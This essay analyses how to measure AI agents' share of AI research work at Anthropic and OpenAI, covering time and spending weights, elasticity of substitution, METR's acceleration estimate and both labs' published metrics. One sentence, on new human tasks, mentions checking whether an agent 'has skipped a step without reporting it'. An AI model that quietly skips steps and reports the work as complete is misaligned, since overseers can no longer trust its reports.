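Most of the relevant replies to the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong agreed that AI changes what code people write. One commenter noted that "the denominator isn't fixed". A tool that is good at one type of code, such as automated tests, should lead people to write more of it. That type could grow to 90% of new code while replacing only a little human coding. Another commenter suggested asking how much longer it would take to release the next Claude without using the current one for coding, which would measure the value of the work directly.

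Others disagreed about how much the extra code was worth. A developer with more than 20 years of experience described what seemed to be AI-written code in which three quarters of the connection points for other programs were unused. Another commenter had seen five times as many lines of comments, error handling and tests as of "real" code, but argued that these additions typically had some value, if only a little.

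AI's share kept growing after this exchange. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it merged.

Greenblatt returned to the subject in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from a staff survey, and Greenblatt complained that the figure's meaning was unclear. The post lists four possible meanings of uplift, including "fraction of work done by AIs". Greenblatt called this measure confusing, partly because it's unclear how to count the time people spend learning enough about a task to instruct an agent, and said it would be hard to convert into a speedup.

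The commenter who called the measure relatively useless was replying to this post. The same commenter also rejected "current work acceleration", which is how much more slowly a company would have done last week's work without AI. Both measures hold the present mix of work fixed. Current work acceleration is essentially METR's uplift on new tasks, so it is likely to overstate the gain in value for the reasons above.

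Greenblatt preferred "serial labor acceleration", which is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, for the company to be just as well off. Greenblatt's best guess for Anthropic was about 1.55 times, with low confidence. The commenter thought this measure was better but still not ideal, because even much faster people would write less code by hand than ordinary people write with AI, and would do more of other kinds of work instead. That shift seems more like an advantage of the measure, because the company could replace a thousand marginal tests with a few better experiments, and a measure of value should allow for that.

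### Faster progress at Anthropic

Better models are a more direct sign of useful work than more code, since code for an unused dashboard doesn't raise a model's test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up model improvement. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff conducted the review from August 12 to October 29. METR studied internal benchmark results and training data and interviewed about 15 employees.

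The main measure was an index of performance on tasks with verifiable answers. Anthropic adapted it from an Epoch AI index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had historically, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

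METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also cautioned that the index may not reflect progress on less clearly defined work, and that models may be too closely tuned to the benchmarks.

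A 1.9-fold increase in progress would require a larger increase in useful labor, because progress also depends on compute. Greenblatt's April post gives a rough formula for converting one into the other:

speedup in progress = ⅔ × (labor speedup)^0.55 + ⅓

The third that does not change represents progress from larger training runs. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it raised the rate to 1.72, and the formula gives a labor speedup of about 3.8 times. Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55 times labor speedup would have raised the rate to only 1.18. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That now looks too low, though it is still consistent with the lowest of METR's estimates.

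Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gives an even larger labor speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires discovering better methods about two to three times as fast. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, the labor speedup must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current labor speedup at perhaps ten times, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

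The calculated figure is close to the highest estimate in Anthropic's informal staff polls, which was 12 times. METR gave those polls little weight because respondents had not thought much about their answers. The match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculated figure depends heavily on the assumed importance of compute.

Even a fourfold labor speedup would be hard to explain if agents mostly produced code that nobody needed. But agents could have achieved that speedup by helping researchers finish experiments they would have run anyway, so it doesn't show that the added work was valuable. To judge the value of the added work, METR would need to know which experiments Anthropic would have skipped without agents and how much those experiments improved its models.

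## Where human time and spending go when some tasks become cheap

The simplest way to update historical weights is to log people's time again once agents are in use. After the example lab's mix of work changes, its people spend 300 hours on core code, 300 on ablations, 100 on tests and tools, and 300 on deciding and reviewing. Weighting the same four scores by those hours gives

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.305

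The automated share is 30.5% when weighted by current human hours, below the historical 33%. Agents do 44.4% of the same work when it is measured in human-equivalent hours.

### Why a new time log can mislead

A time log includes only the part of each task that agents leave to people. For each kind of work,

new human hours = old hours × g × (1 − a)

Work on tests and tools grew fivefold, but people now do only a fifth of it, so they still spend 100 hours on it. Ablation work doubled and people now do half of it, so they still spend 300 hours on it. A time log would show no change in either, even though they account for 700 of the 800 added hours of work. It would show only that people moved 100 hours from core code, where agents can do a quarter of the work, to deciding and reviewing, where agents can do none. That move lowers the average share of work agents can do, weighted by logged hours,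 from 33% to 30.5%.

A task that needs no human time gets no weight. Suppose that a year later agents can do all of the tests and tools, and nothing else changes. People now spend 300 hours on each of the other three kinds of work, and the weighted average falls to 25% because agents have finished taking over the fourth.

The 30.5% also doesn't measure what share of people's current hours agents could take over, because the scores describe whole tasks and agents have already done the parts they can. In this simplified lab, the present agents could take over none of the 1,000 hours that people still work. To find out how much time a better agent would save, the lab would have to test it on the parts of tasks that people still do.

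### A model of spending

Spending can change in the same way as time. When a kind of work gets cheaper, a lab does more of it but pays less for each piece, so its total spending on that work could rise or fall. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is roughly the percentage by which the amount of one kind of work rises, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1%.

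Suppose a lab divides a fixed budget between two kinds of work and starts by spending the same on each. The standard model, which assumes that σ never changes, gives the lab's total output as

Y = (½x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x and y are the amounts of the two kinds of work, valued at their original prices. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of x times y. If the price of the first kind falls to a fraction p of its old level, the lab gets the most from its budget by choosing

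x/y = p^(−σ)

Multiplying by p gives the ratio of spending, p^(1−σ). The table shows what happens when the price of the first kind falls to a tenth.

| Elasticity (σ) | Cheap work's share of spending | Its share of quantity, at old prices | Change in cheap work | Change in other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 99% | × 18 | × 0.18 |
| 1 | 50% | 91% | × 10 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% | × 4.8 | × 1.5 |
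| 0 | 9% | 50% | × 1.8 | × 1.8 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the lab does almost five times as much of the cheap work and spends about half as much on it. An analyst who saw only the accounts might mistake the drop in spending for a loss of interest in this work. The cheap work's share of quantity rises at every elasticity above zero, but its share of spending rises only at elasticities above 1. Below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, so having more of one makes the lab want more of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes, and the lab largely abandons the more expensive kind.

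This model can't fully explain the changes in the example lab. Deciding and reviewing grew by half although agents didn't make it cheaper, while core code got cheaper but didn't grow. If the lab had simply moved toward cheaper work, core code would have grown more than deciding and reviewing. Deciding and reviewing grew because the added experiments and code produced more for people to read.

### Baumol and the work that stays slow

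William Baumol described the general problem in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). Factories need less and less labor to make the same goods, but a half-hour horn quintet still takes two and a half hours of labor from its five players. As wages rise across the economy, live music becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep wanting music and goods in the same proportions, a growing share of the workforce has to work in the sector where productivity grows slowly, and the whole economy's growth slows toward that sector's rate.

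In the example lab, deciding and reviewing is like the horn quintet, because it still takes as much human time as before. Suppose agents could do everything else for free, but the lab needed all four kinds of work in their old proportions, which is an elasticity of zero. People would spend all of their 1,000 hours deciding and reviewing, which used to take 200, so the lab could do five times as much work as before. Better agents could not raise this limit unless they also helped with deciding and reviewing. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit would be 25 times the old output, and at 1 or above there would be no limit. A forecast of how much cheap agents can increase a lab's output is therefore extremely sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody knows well.

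In its September 2026 report, OpenAI predicts something like Baumol's result, with the least automatable tasks taking up a larger share of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. The prediction seems sound, but which tasks are least automatable may change quickly, whereas Baumol could assume that music would keep taking as much time to perform. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI staff credited people with a sample of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. They said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that their own advantage in ideas would last.

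*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI becoming cheaper at tasks it already does and AI becoming able to do tasks that only people could do before. The paper assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1 for research tasks. In the two-part example above, with an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold fall in price raises total output to 2.3 times the original. Another tenfold fall raises it to 3.3 times, and making the cheap work free would raise it only to 4 times. If agents could instead do half of the remaining expensive work at the same low price after the first fall, output would reach 4.2 times the original. When kinds of work are complements, extending what agents can do soon raises output more than making them cheaper does.

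### Can labor replace compute?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how easily compute replaces labor. It uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A larger increase in a company's research compute per employee in response suggests that compute replaces labor more easily.

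Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers and compute are strong substitutes. But the newest models have grown so much that an experiment that would have been informative in 2016 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at the size of the newest models. Those experiments became more expensive over time, and the estimated elasticity under this measure is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers, human or AI, produce no faster progress unless the number of large experiments also grows.

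The two estimates imply opposite changes in labor's share of spending. If a lab spent equal amounts on labor and compute, and the price of labor fell to a tenth of its original level, labor's share would rise from 50% to 97% under the first estimate and fall to 9% under the second.

Both views have plausible arguments. More labor can substitute for compute if researchers choose their experiments more carefully and learn from small ones. Skeptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea at full size. Whether small experiments predict the results of large ones matters a lot for revived work, because cheap labor mostly brings back small experiments.

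Whitfill and Wu raise several objections to their own results. Adding the size of the newest models to the calculation completely changed the answer, which counts against the estimate of 2.58 because the answer should not have changed if the simple version were right. For the second version, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, because the companies don't publish it. They based that fraction on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of large experiments that each company could run, which is one of the two inputs they are studying. The estimate of −0.10 therefore comes entirely from how the number of employees changed with relative prices, and those headcounts include staff who do no research.

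The 2.58 estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. With data only from 2020 onward, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make labor and compute mild complements. They describe all the variations as qualitatively similar, but for a lab predicting its spending, whether the estimate is above or below 1 matters most.

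Other models of AI research use elasticities for different pairs of inputs.

| Source | Inputs compared | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, simple version | Research compute and human labor | 2.58 | Estimated from company data |
| Whitfill and Wu, second version | Experiments at the size of the newest models and human labor | About 0 | Estimated from company data |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Different research tasks | Between 0 and 1 | Assumed |
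| Kwa, simplest version | Code and other research work | 1 | Assumed |

To predict its own mix, the example lab would need the elasticity between ablations, tests and core code, and none of these figures measures it. Applying the 2.58 to substitution between kinds of work would be a mistake, because a lab could find it easy to replace compute with thought and still need tests and core code in fairly fixed proportions.

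The lab could roughly estimate the elasticity from its own records. Relative to core code, the human time needed per task fell by a factor of 3.75 for tests and tools, and the amount of this work grew fivefold, which implies an elasticity of ln 5 / ln 3.75, or about 1.2. For ablations, time per task fell by a factor of 1.5 relative to core code and the amount of work doubled, which implies an elasticity of about 1.7. Real figures would need more caution, since growth in compute also adds ablations.

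### Agent spending and labor cost at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of its researchers' agent use with the cost of human labor. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI valued the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day, based on the list prices that outside customers pay. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At list prices, this much agent use would cost more than a researcher whose pay and benefits total less than $600,000.

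Suppose the median researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 a day. Agents would then make up 38% of the combined spending on that researcher and their agents. In mid-August, median agent use at OpenAI was just over $600 a day, which would have been about 13% of the combined spending. A fourfold increase in two months fits the trend in the value of researchers' agent use that Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers use as much as $23,000 of agent labor a day.

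In the model, a rising share of spending implies an elasticity above 1 only when the rise comes from a fall in the price of a given service. OpenAI's agents also became able to do more, and researchers were still learning which tasks to give them. Either change would raise spending at any elasticity.

Agents look much more important when measured by hours than by spending. The Rundown AI reports that in October agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, agents accounted for 85% of total hours. The comparison is loose because it sets an average beside a median and treats an hour of agent time as equal to an hour of human time. Still, it shows that shares of hours and spending can differ widely within the same organization.

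List prices probably overstate what the agents cost OpenAI to run. But when chips are scarce, the chips running a researcher's agents can't also serve customers or train models, so the list price may be closer to what the company gives up.

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team of ten lost four people and gave each of the other six $2,400 of agent use a day, the agents would cost $14,400 a day. The trade would save money only if each departing person cost more than $3,600 a day, or $900,000 a year. The respondents didn't have to pay for the staff or the agents, so their answers are better evidence that they find agents useful than that the spending is worthwhile.

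### Compute, reviewers and decisions

Even when cheap labor makes a type of task worth doing, a lab may not have enough compute or staff time to do every such task. Suppose the example lab has 1,000 skipped ablations like the $700 one, and each needs $400 of compute and 45 minutes of checking by an engineer. The lab has $200,000 for compute and 300 engineer hours for checking. That is enough compute for 500 attempts but enough checking time for only 400, so the lab runs 400 and, at an 80% success rate, gets 320 good results.

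Halving the agent's price would change nothing. Raising its success rate to 90% would give 360 good results, because engineers would waste less time on failures. Cutting the checking time to 30 minutes would do more. The lab could then check 600 attempts, but compute would limit it to 500, which at the original success rate gives 400 good results. Even faster checking wouldn't help. An analyst who assumed that all 1,000 ablations would come back as soon as they passed the cost threshold would have overestimated their growth by a factor of two or more.

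*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running experiments, running AI agents and training new models as three separate potential bottlenecks, alongside human labor. If a lab draws all three from the same supply of chips, adding agents can leave fewer chips for the experiments those agents propose. A budget that priced agents only by the words they produce would leave out this effect. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

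Reviewers are harder to add than compute, because a new reviewer has to understand the project first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) takes its title from this problem. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) cites research on public code in which projects accepted agents' proposed changes less often than people's. Someone has to read at least part of a rejected change, even though it adds nothing to the product. Publishing faster than people can check can also let errors through. The day after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

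Even a correct result has little effect until somebody acts on it. If researchers meet weekly to decide which changes go into the next model, and can discuss ten per meeting, they can consider about 500 a year. Once there are more results than that, some won't be discussed. Another ablation may still help researchers choose which ten to discuss, but it will be worth less than when results were scarce.

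Many experiments running at once may also repeat each other. Growth models of research represent this with a parameter, λ, that is below 1 when parallel projects duplicate some of their work. At a λ of 0.5, doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by only 41%. Agents working for different people might not notice that they are testing the same idea, though two engineers in the same room probably would.

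### Work that agents create

Agents also give people new things to do. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation takes tasks away from workers (the displacement effect), while new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines restore some of the demand for their labor (the reinstatement effect). They estimate that in the United States the two effects roughly balanced over the four decades after the Second World War, but displacement was clearly larger over the next three.

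In the example lab, the added work happens to take up exactly the human time that agents saved. Most of that time goes to more of the same ablations, tests and tools. Only the extra 100 hours of deciding and reviewing could include new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, such as writing instructions for an agent or checking whether it has skipped a step without reporting it.

Writing instructions for AI agents has already left a large public record. Developers can give an agent a "skill" file, which explains how to do a particular job and when to use the method. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) used a dataset of about 3.8 million such files, collected in July 2026 from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 888,000 remained after they removed files that were unavailable, too short, not in English, unrelated to work or duplicates. The number of files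 is a poor measure of human hours, because an agent can write a skill file too and people can reuse a good one thousands of times. But it does show that specifying work for agents, which would have had almost no weight in records from a few years ago, has become common.

Some work may be hard to specify this way. Lee and colleagues compared the files with O*NET task descriptions and found that, among occupations requiring a master's degree or more, the match was weaker in those with higher pay. They suggest that these tasks may be hard to set out in advance, or that professionals with more freedom over their work may be choosing not to set them out. If the first explanation is right, the work of senior researchers who decide what an AI lab tries next could also be hard to specify.

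Checking is also widespread outside software. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. On average, the academics asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about one request in three, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. This may understate the checking, because the messages don't capture checks made outside ChatGPT, such as comparing an answer with a textbook.

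Monitoring several agents at once takes attention even when they are doing well. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. If each agent needed ten minutes of a person's attention every hour, four would take 40 minutes, and one person could supervise at most six. That limit would rise if agents asked for help less often or supervised other agents.

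Alenezi reviews earlier research and argues that as code becomes abundant, the main constraint on software quality becomes specifying what the software should do, controlling its overall design and verifying the result. This matches many developers' experience, but the review doesn't measure how many hours people spend on each task. It is also unclear how long people will keep doing this work. The new tasks Acemoglu and Restrepo describe help workers only while people do them better than machines, and checking code against a clear specification seems easier to automate than choosing a research direction.

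The example lab's records would combine both under "deciding and reviewing". Suppose agents learned to do all 100 of the added hours, while people still did the original 200. Agents would then do 900 of the lab's 1,800 human-equivalent hours, or 50%, but the historical 33% wouldn't change, because this reviewing wasn't part of the old work. To see the difference, the lab would have to log people's time supervising agents separately from their time deciding what to research.

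## How Anthropic and OpenAI measure agents' share of their research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to publish measures of agents' role in their research. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, while agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. These figures don't show which company is more automated, because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of work that reaches a certain level of automation, and OpenAI's is the ratio of agents' running time to human working time, so neither gives the fraction of work that agents do.

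### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Both companies use the task list that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Anthropic uses the list's levels of automation, and OpenAI uses its categories to sort what agents write. The categories cover six phases of the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and systems, building code and datasets, running experiments and hardware, analyzing results, and communicating them. Each phase has subcategories, which contain individual tasks. The running phase, for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to customers reliable.

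Epoch compiled its tasks from earlier research and brainstorming, then rated how far current AI automates each one.

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything |
| 1 | AI is occasionally handy, but the work is done as before |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
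| 4 (leads) | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 (autonomous) | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch admits the ratings are quite subjective. They are also only a ranking. Moving a task from level 3 to level 4 may save much more human time than moving it from 1 to 2, so an average rating of 3 doesn't mean AI does three fifths of the work.

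Counting the tasks at each level has a different problem. Epoch divided a task whenever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times, and it used finer divisions where research taste matters, such as in deciding whether to scale up a training method. This helps to show partial automation, but it also gives finely divided work more weight in the count. Suppose writing experiment code and choosing what to scale up each take 100 hours. The list divides coding into five equal tasks, four of which AI leads, and keeps choosing as one task, which people lead. AI then leads four of the six tasks, or 67%, but only 80 of the 200 hours, or 40%. If the list also divided choosing into five tasks, all led by people, AI would lead four of the ten tasks, which matches its 40% share of the hours.

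Weights based on hours would fix this, but they wouldn't fix another problem Epoch warns about, which is that AI may do research in ways that a list of human workflows misses. A human team might pick five ablations, run them and write a memo. Agents might instead run 500 variations and keep the best. The list has entries for choosing experiments and writing memos, which people might still do by hand now and then. An analyst who rated only those entries could find little automation in a lab where agents were making most of the progress.

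### From 15,000 tasks to 26%

Anthropic built its own list for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the main steps. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes. The 378 categories at the finest level cover about 40 sampled tasks each on average. Claude then investigated how staff did the work and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

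In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so nearly two thirds was at level 3, where people still direct the AI closely.

A list drawn from real records has an advantage over a brainstormed one because it can include work nobody would have thought to list a year earlier. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that employees have taken on "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. A sample from July 2026 should include some of this work.

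Slack messages are a less reliable guide to work that has moved from colleagues to agents. At OpenAI, researchers post fewer requests in a main help channel now that agents can troubleshoot their experiments. If the same has happened at Anthropic, a sample drawn largely from conversations between people would contain too little troubleshooting. Agents are good at troubleshooting, so the 26% would be too low.

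### Why 26% is not an automated share

The automated share counts the fraction of each kind of work that agents can do, so if they can do half of the ablation work, half of those hours count. The 26% figure instead includes all work at level 4, even the part where people supervise, and no work at level 3, where Claude may do a great deal.

Converting one measure into the other requires a guess about how much Claude does at each level. With 26% of the work at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% below that, a cautious guess might be that Claude does 80%, 30% and 10% of the work at those levels. The automated share would then be

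0.26 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.41

More generous guesses of 95%, 70% and 10% would give about 70%. Most of the difference comes from level 3, so Anthropic's automated share depends mainly on work that its headline figure leaves out.

The cutoff may also make progress look more sudden than it was. In a hypothetical example, Claude's contribution to different tasks follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and Claude leads a task when it does at least 75% of the work. If its average contribution is 50%, it leads 0.6% of tasks. If the average rises to 69%, it leads 27%. The average contribution has grown by less than half, but the share of tasks that Claude leads has grown more than fortyfold. The reported rise from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore doesn't show that Claude was doing 26 times as much of the work.

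Because so much work is at level 3, the result is also sensitive to mistakes by the Claude model that assigns the levels. If it wrongly moved 10% of level 3 work up to level 4, and 10% of level 4 work down to level 3, a true share of about 21% would appear as 26%. The errors don't cancel because there is three times as much work at level 3 as at level 4. The February figure is some evidence that the error rate is lower than this. If half of the work had been at level 3 then, a 10% error rate would have put about 5% at level 4, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. But this check is weak if Claude was doing so little in February that few tasks were near the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

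Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators could help check Claude's ratings by rating a sample of tasks themselves and comparing the results, especially at the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

### Which month's work, and whose hours

IT之家's account doesn't state how Anthropic weights the tasks or counts work that only agents do. Weighting the tasks by people's working time would be a natural choice, but the several ways of doing this can give very different results.

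The measured increase can depend on which month's list of work is used. IT之家 mentions only the July sample, so Anthropic probably applied the July list to February's work as well. The index would then be a fixed basket from the end of the period, which includes work added since February. Suppose the July list covers 100 hours of work, 16 of which nobody did in February. Claude leads 14 of those 16 hours and 12 of the other 84, and it led none in February. Its share rises from zero to 26% on the July list, but only to about 14% on a list made in February. The July list therefore gives a larger increase if Claude leads added work more often than old work. Using a separate list for each month would show a similar increase in this example, but that increase would reflect both better agents and a different mix of work.

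The choice of hours matters even more. People spend little time on a task once Claude leads it, so weighting by current human time makes such tasks count for little. Suppose people spend a tenth of the time they would need by hand on tasks that Claude leads, and half the time they would need on everything else. If 26% of people's current time goes to tasks that Claude leads, then out of every 100 hours, those 26 correspond to 260 human-equivalent hours and the other 74 to 148. Claude would lead about 64% of the work in human-equivalent hours. If the 26% is already in human-equivalent hours, tasks that Claude leads take only about 7% of people's time.

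Using time records from before agents were in use would avoid this distortion, but it would give no weight to work that agents have added. Counting every sampled task equally would require no time records, but it would probably overstate Claude's share because short tasks tend to be easier for agents.

Anthropic's compute figures have a similar problem with units. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety research, or about 12% counting only AI-based research work. According to IT之家, Anthropic warns that these percentages don't represent its overall effort on safety, since safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Measuring hours instead of compute would give safety research more weight.

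If Anthropic later updates the weights to match how people currently spend their time, the index could miss much of the next improvement. In the same example, suppose Claude begins to lead a kind of work that took people 24 hours in July. With the July weights, Claude's share rises from 26% to 50%. But people now need only 4.8 hours for that work. If they spend the time they save on work that Claude doesn't lead, Claude's share with the updated weights is only 31%.

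Human-time weights also leave out work that only agents do, such as restarting failed jobs overnight when nobody is reading the logs. If the July list contains 100 human-equivalent hours and Claude leads 26 of them, adding 20 hours of such work would raise its share from 26% to 38% (46 of 120 hours). Leaving this work out therefore lowers the share, although counting it at the full number of hours a human would need could exaggerate its importance.

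This also makes it harder to interpret the absence of level 5 work. Level 5 means little or no human involvement, so weights based on human time almost ignore such work, and a sample of conversations is likely to miss it. Grouping tasks into categories could also hide some of it. If Claude does 30 of the 40 tasks in a category on its own, but people supervise the other ten, the whole category might be rated level 4. It is safer to conclude that Anthropic found no fully autonomous category among those it measured than that Claude never works alone.

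### Automation and ability

The index measures how Anthropic's staff use Claude, which depends on their trust in it and the company's rules as well as on its ability. A manager who insists on approving every step of a task may keep it at level 3 even if Claude could do it alone. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down, and that shift could happen without any change in the models. Some people have used the index as evidence of how soon AI will surpass human researchers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) correctly says that the index doesn't test a prediction that this will happen within nine months, which an unnamed contact at Anthropic gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

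It is also not yet safe to compare the index across companies. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on the Korean forum for the software library PyTorch, notes that Anthropic suggests other developers publish the same measurements. But two labs with the same agents could report very different shares if one spends more time on work that agents do well. Anthropic calls its measures a prototype and, according to IT之家, acknowledges that comparisons would need common methods and independent verification.

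### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI instead measures how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In its September 2026 report, it grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and found that success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups.

But researchers can raise a success rate just by changing which tasks they delegate. In this invented example, every task would take a person three hours and the agents don't improve.

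| Kind of task | Success rate, both months | Tasks delegated in January | Tasks delegated in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 80% | 10 | 50 |
| Writing serving code | 20% | 90 | 50 |
| Tasks completed | | 26 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The overall rate almost doubles because researchers now give agents fewer of the tasks they usually fail at. This might happen because people learn what agents are good at, or because monitoring every minor run becomes worthwhile once agents are cheap.

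Better models almost certainly account for some of the real increase, and a change in delegation as large as the one in the table seems unlikely. But the mix of work at OpenAI changed, and monitoring of training runs grew notably. That would tend to raise the success rate if monitoring is easier for agents than most other work.

Other changes would lower it. OpenAI also reports that researchers are delegating more high-level tasks and longer tasks. Separating tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task that requires judgment may be much harder than three hours of routine work. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 50%. If the agents improve to 90% and 40%, but four fifths of the delegated tasks are now difficult, the overall rate is still 50% despite the agents'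 large improvement.

It is therefore hard to tell whether a rise in the overall success rate overstates or understates the agents' progress. Comparing January with July separately for each type of work would remove most of the effect of changes in what people delegate, if the tasks within each type stayed similar.

Success is also hard to measure. OpenAI used an agent to classify the outcome of each task, and the results covered only tasks whose outcome the agent could establish. This probably excludes a larger share of exploratory research than of ordinary coding, since it is often unclear whether exploration has succeeded. If 30 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 40 have unclear outcomes, the measured success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%. OpenAI also left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which makes the results less noisy but may exclude rare types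 of work.

Even a perfectly measured success rate wouldn't give the automated share, because it covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. If they delegated 40% of all their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents succeeded at half of those, agents would complete 20% of the total. The delegated tasks may also include revived tasks, which might be easier for agents than the work people kept for themselves. People also stepped in during over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so agents didn't complete those alone. But counting only unaided successes would leave out the work agents did on tasks where they needed help. An agent that needs one five-minute correction during a three-hour task still saves a researcher almost all of that time.

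### What an agent-workday measures

OpenAI's other widely reported measure, the agent-workday, is eight hours of an agent's running time. Agents' total running time across the research organization was below total human labor until June 2026, and by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, presents this as agents doing three days of work for every day researchers do. That would be true only if an hour of running time accomplished as much as an hour of human work.

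An agent's running time can be much longer or shorter than the human-equivalent hours for its work. For example, one agent might quickly write a script, another might watch a training run overnight, and a third might try to fix a bug but fail. An engineer could have monitored the training run by checking it for three minutes every hour.

| Job | Running time | Agent-workdays | Human-equivalent hours |
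|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a script | 15 minutes | 0.03 | 4 |
| Watching a training run | 12 hours | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Failing to fix a bug | 6 hours | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total | 18.25 hours | 2.28 | 4.6 |

The agents log more than two workdays but do only 4.6 hours of human-equivalent work, almost all of it in the first 15 minutes. If a better agent took one hour to fix the bug, which would have taken an engineer eight, the total would fall to 1.66 agent-workdays while the work done would rise to 12.6 human-equivalent hours. Agent-workdays could therefore fall because agents got better.

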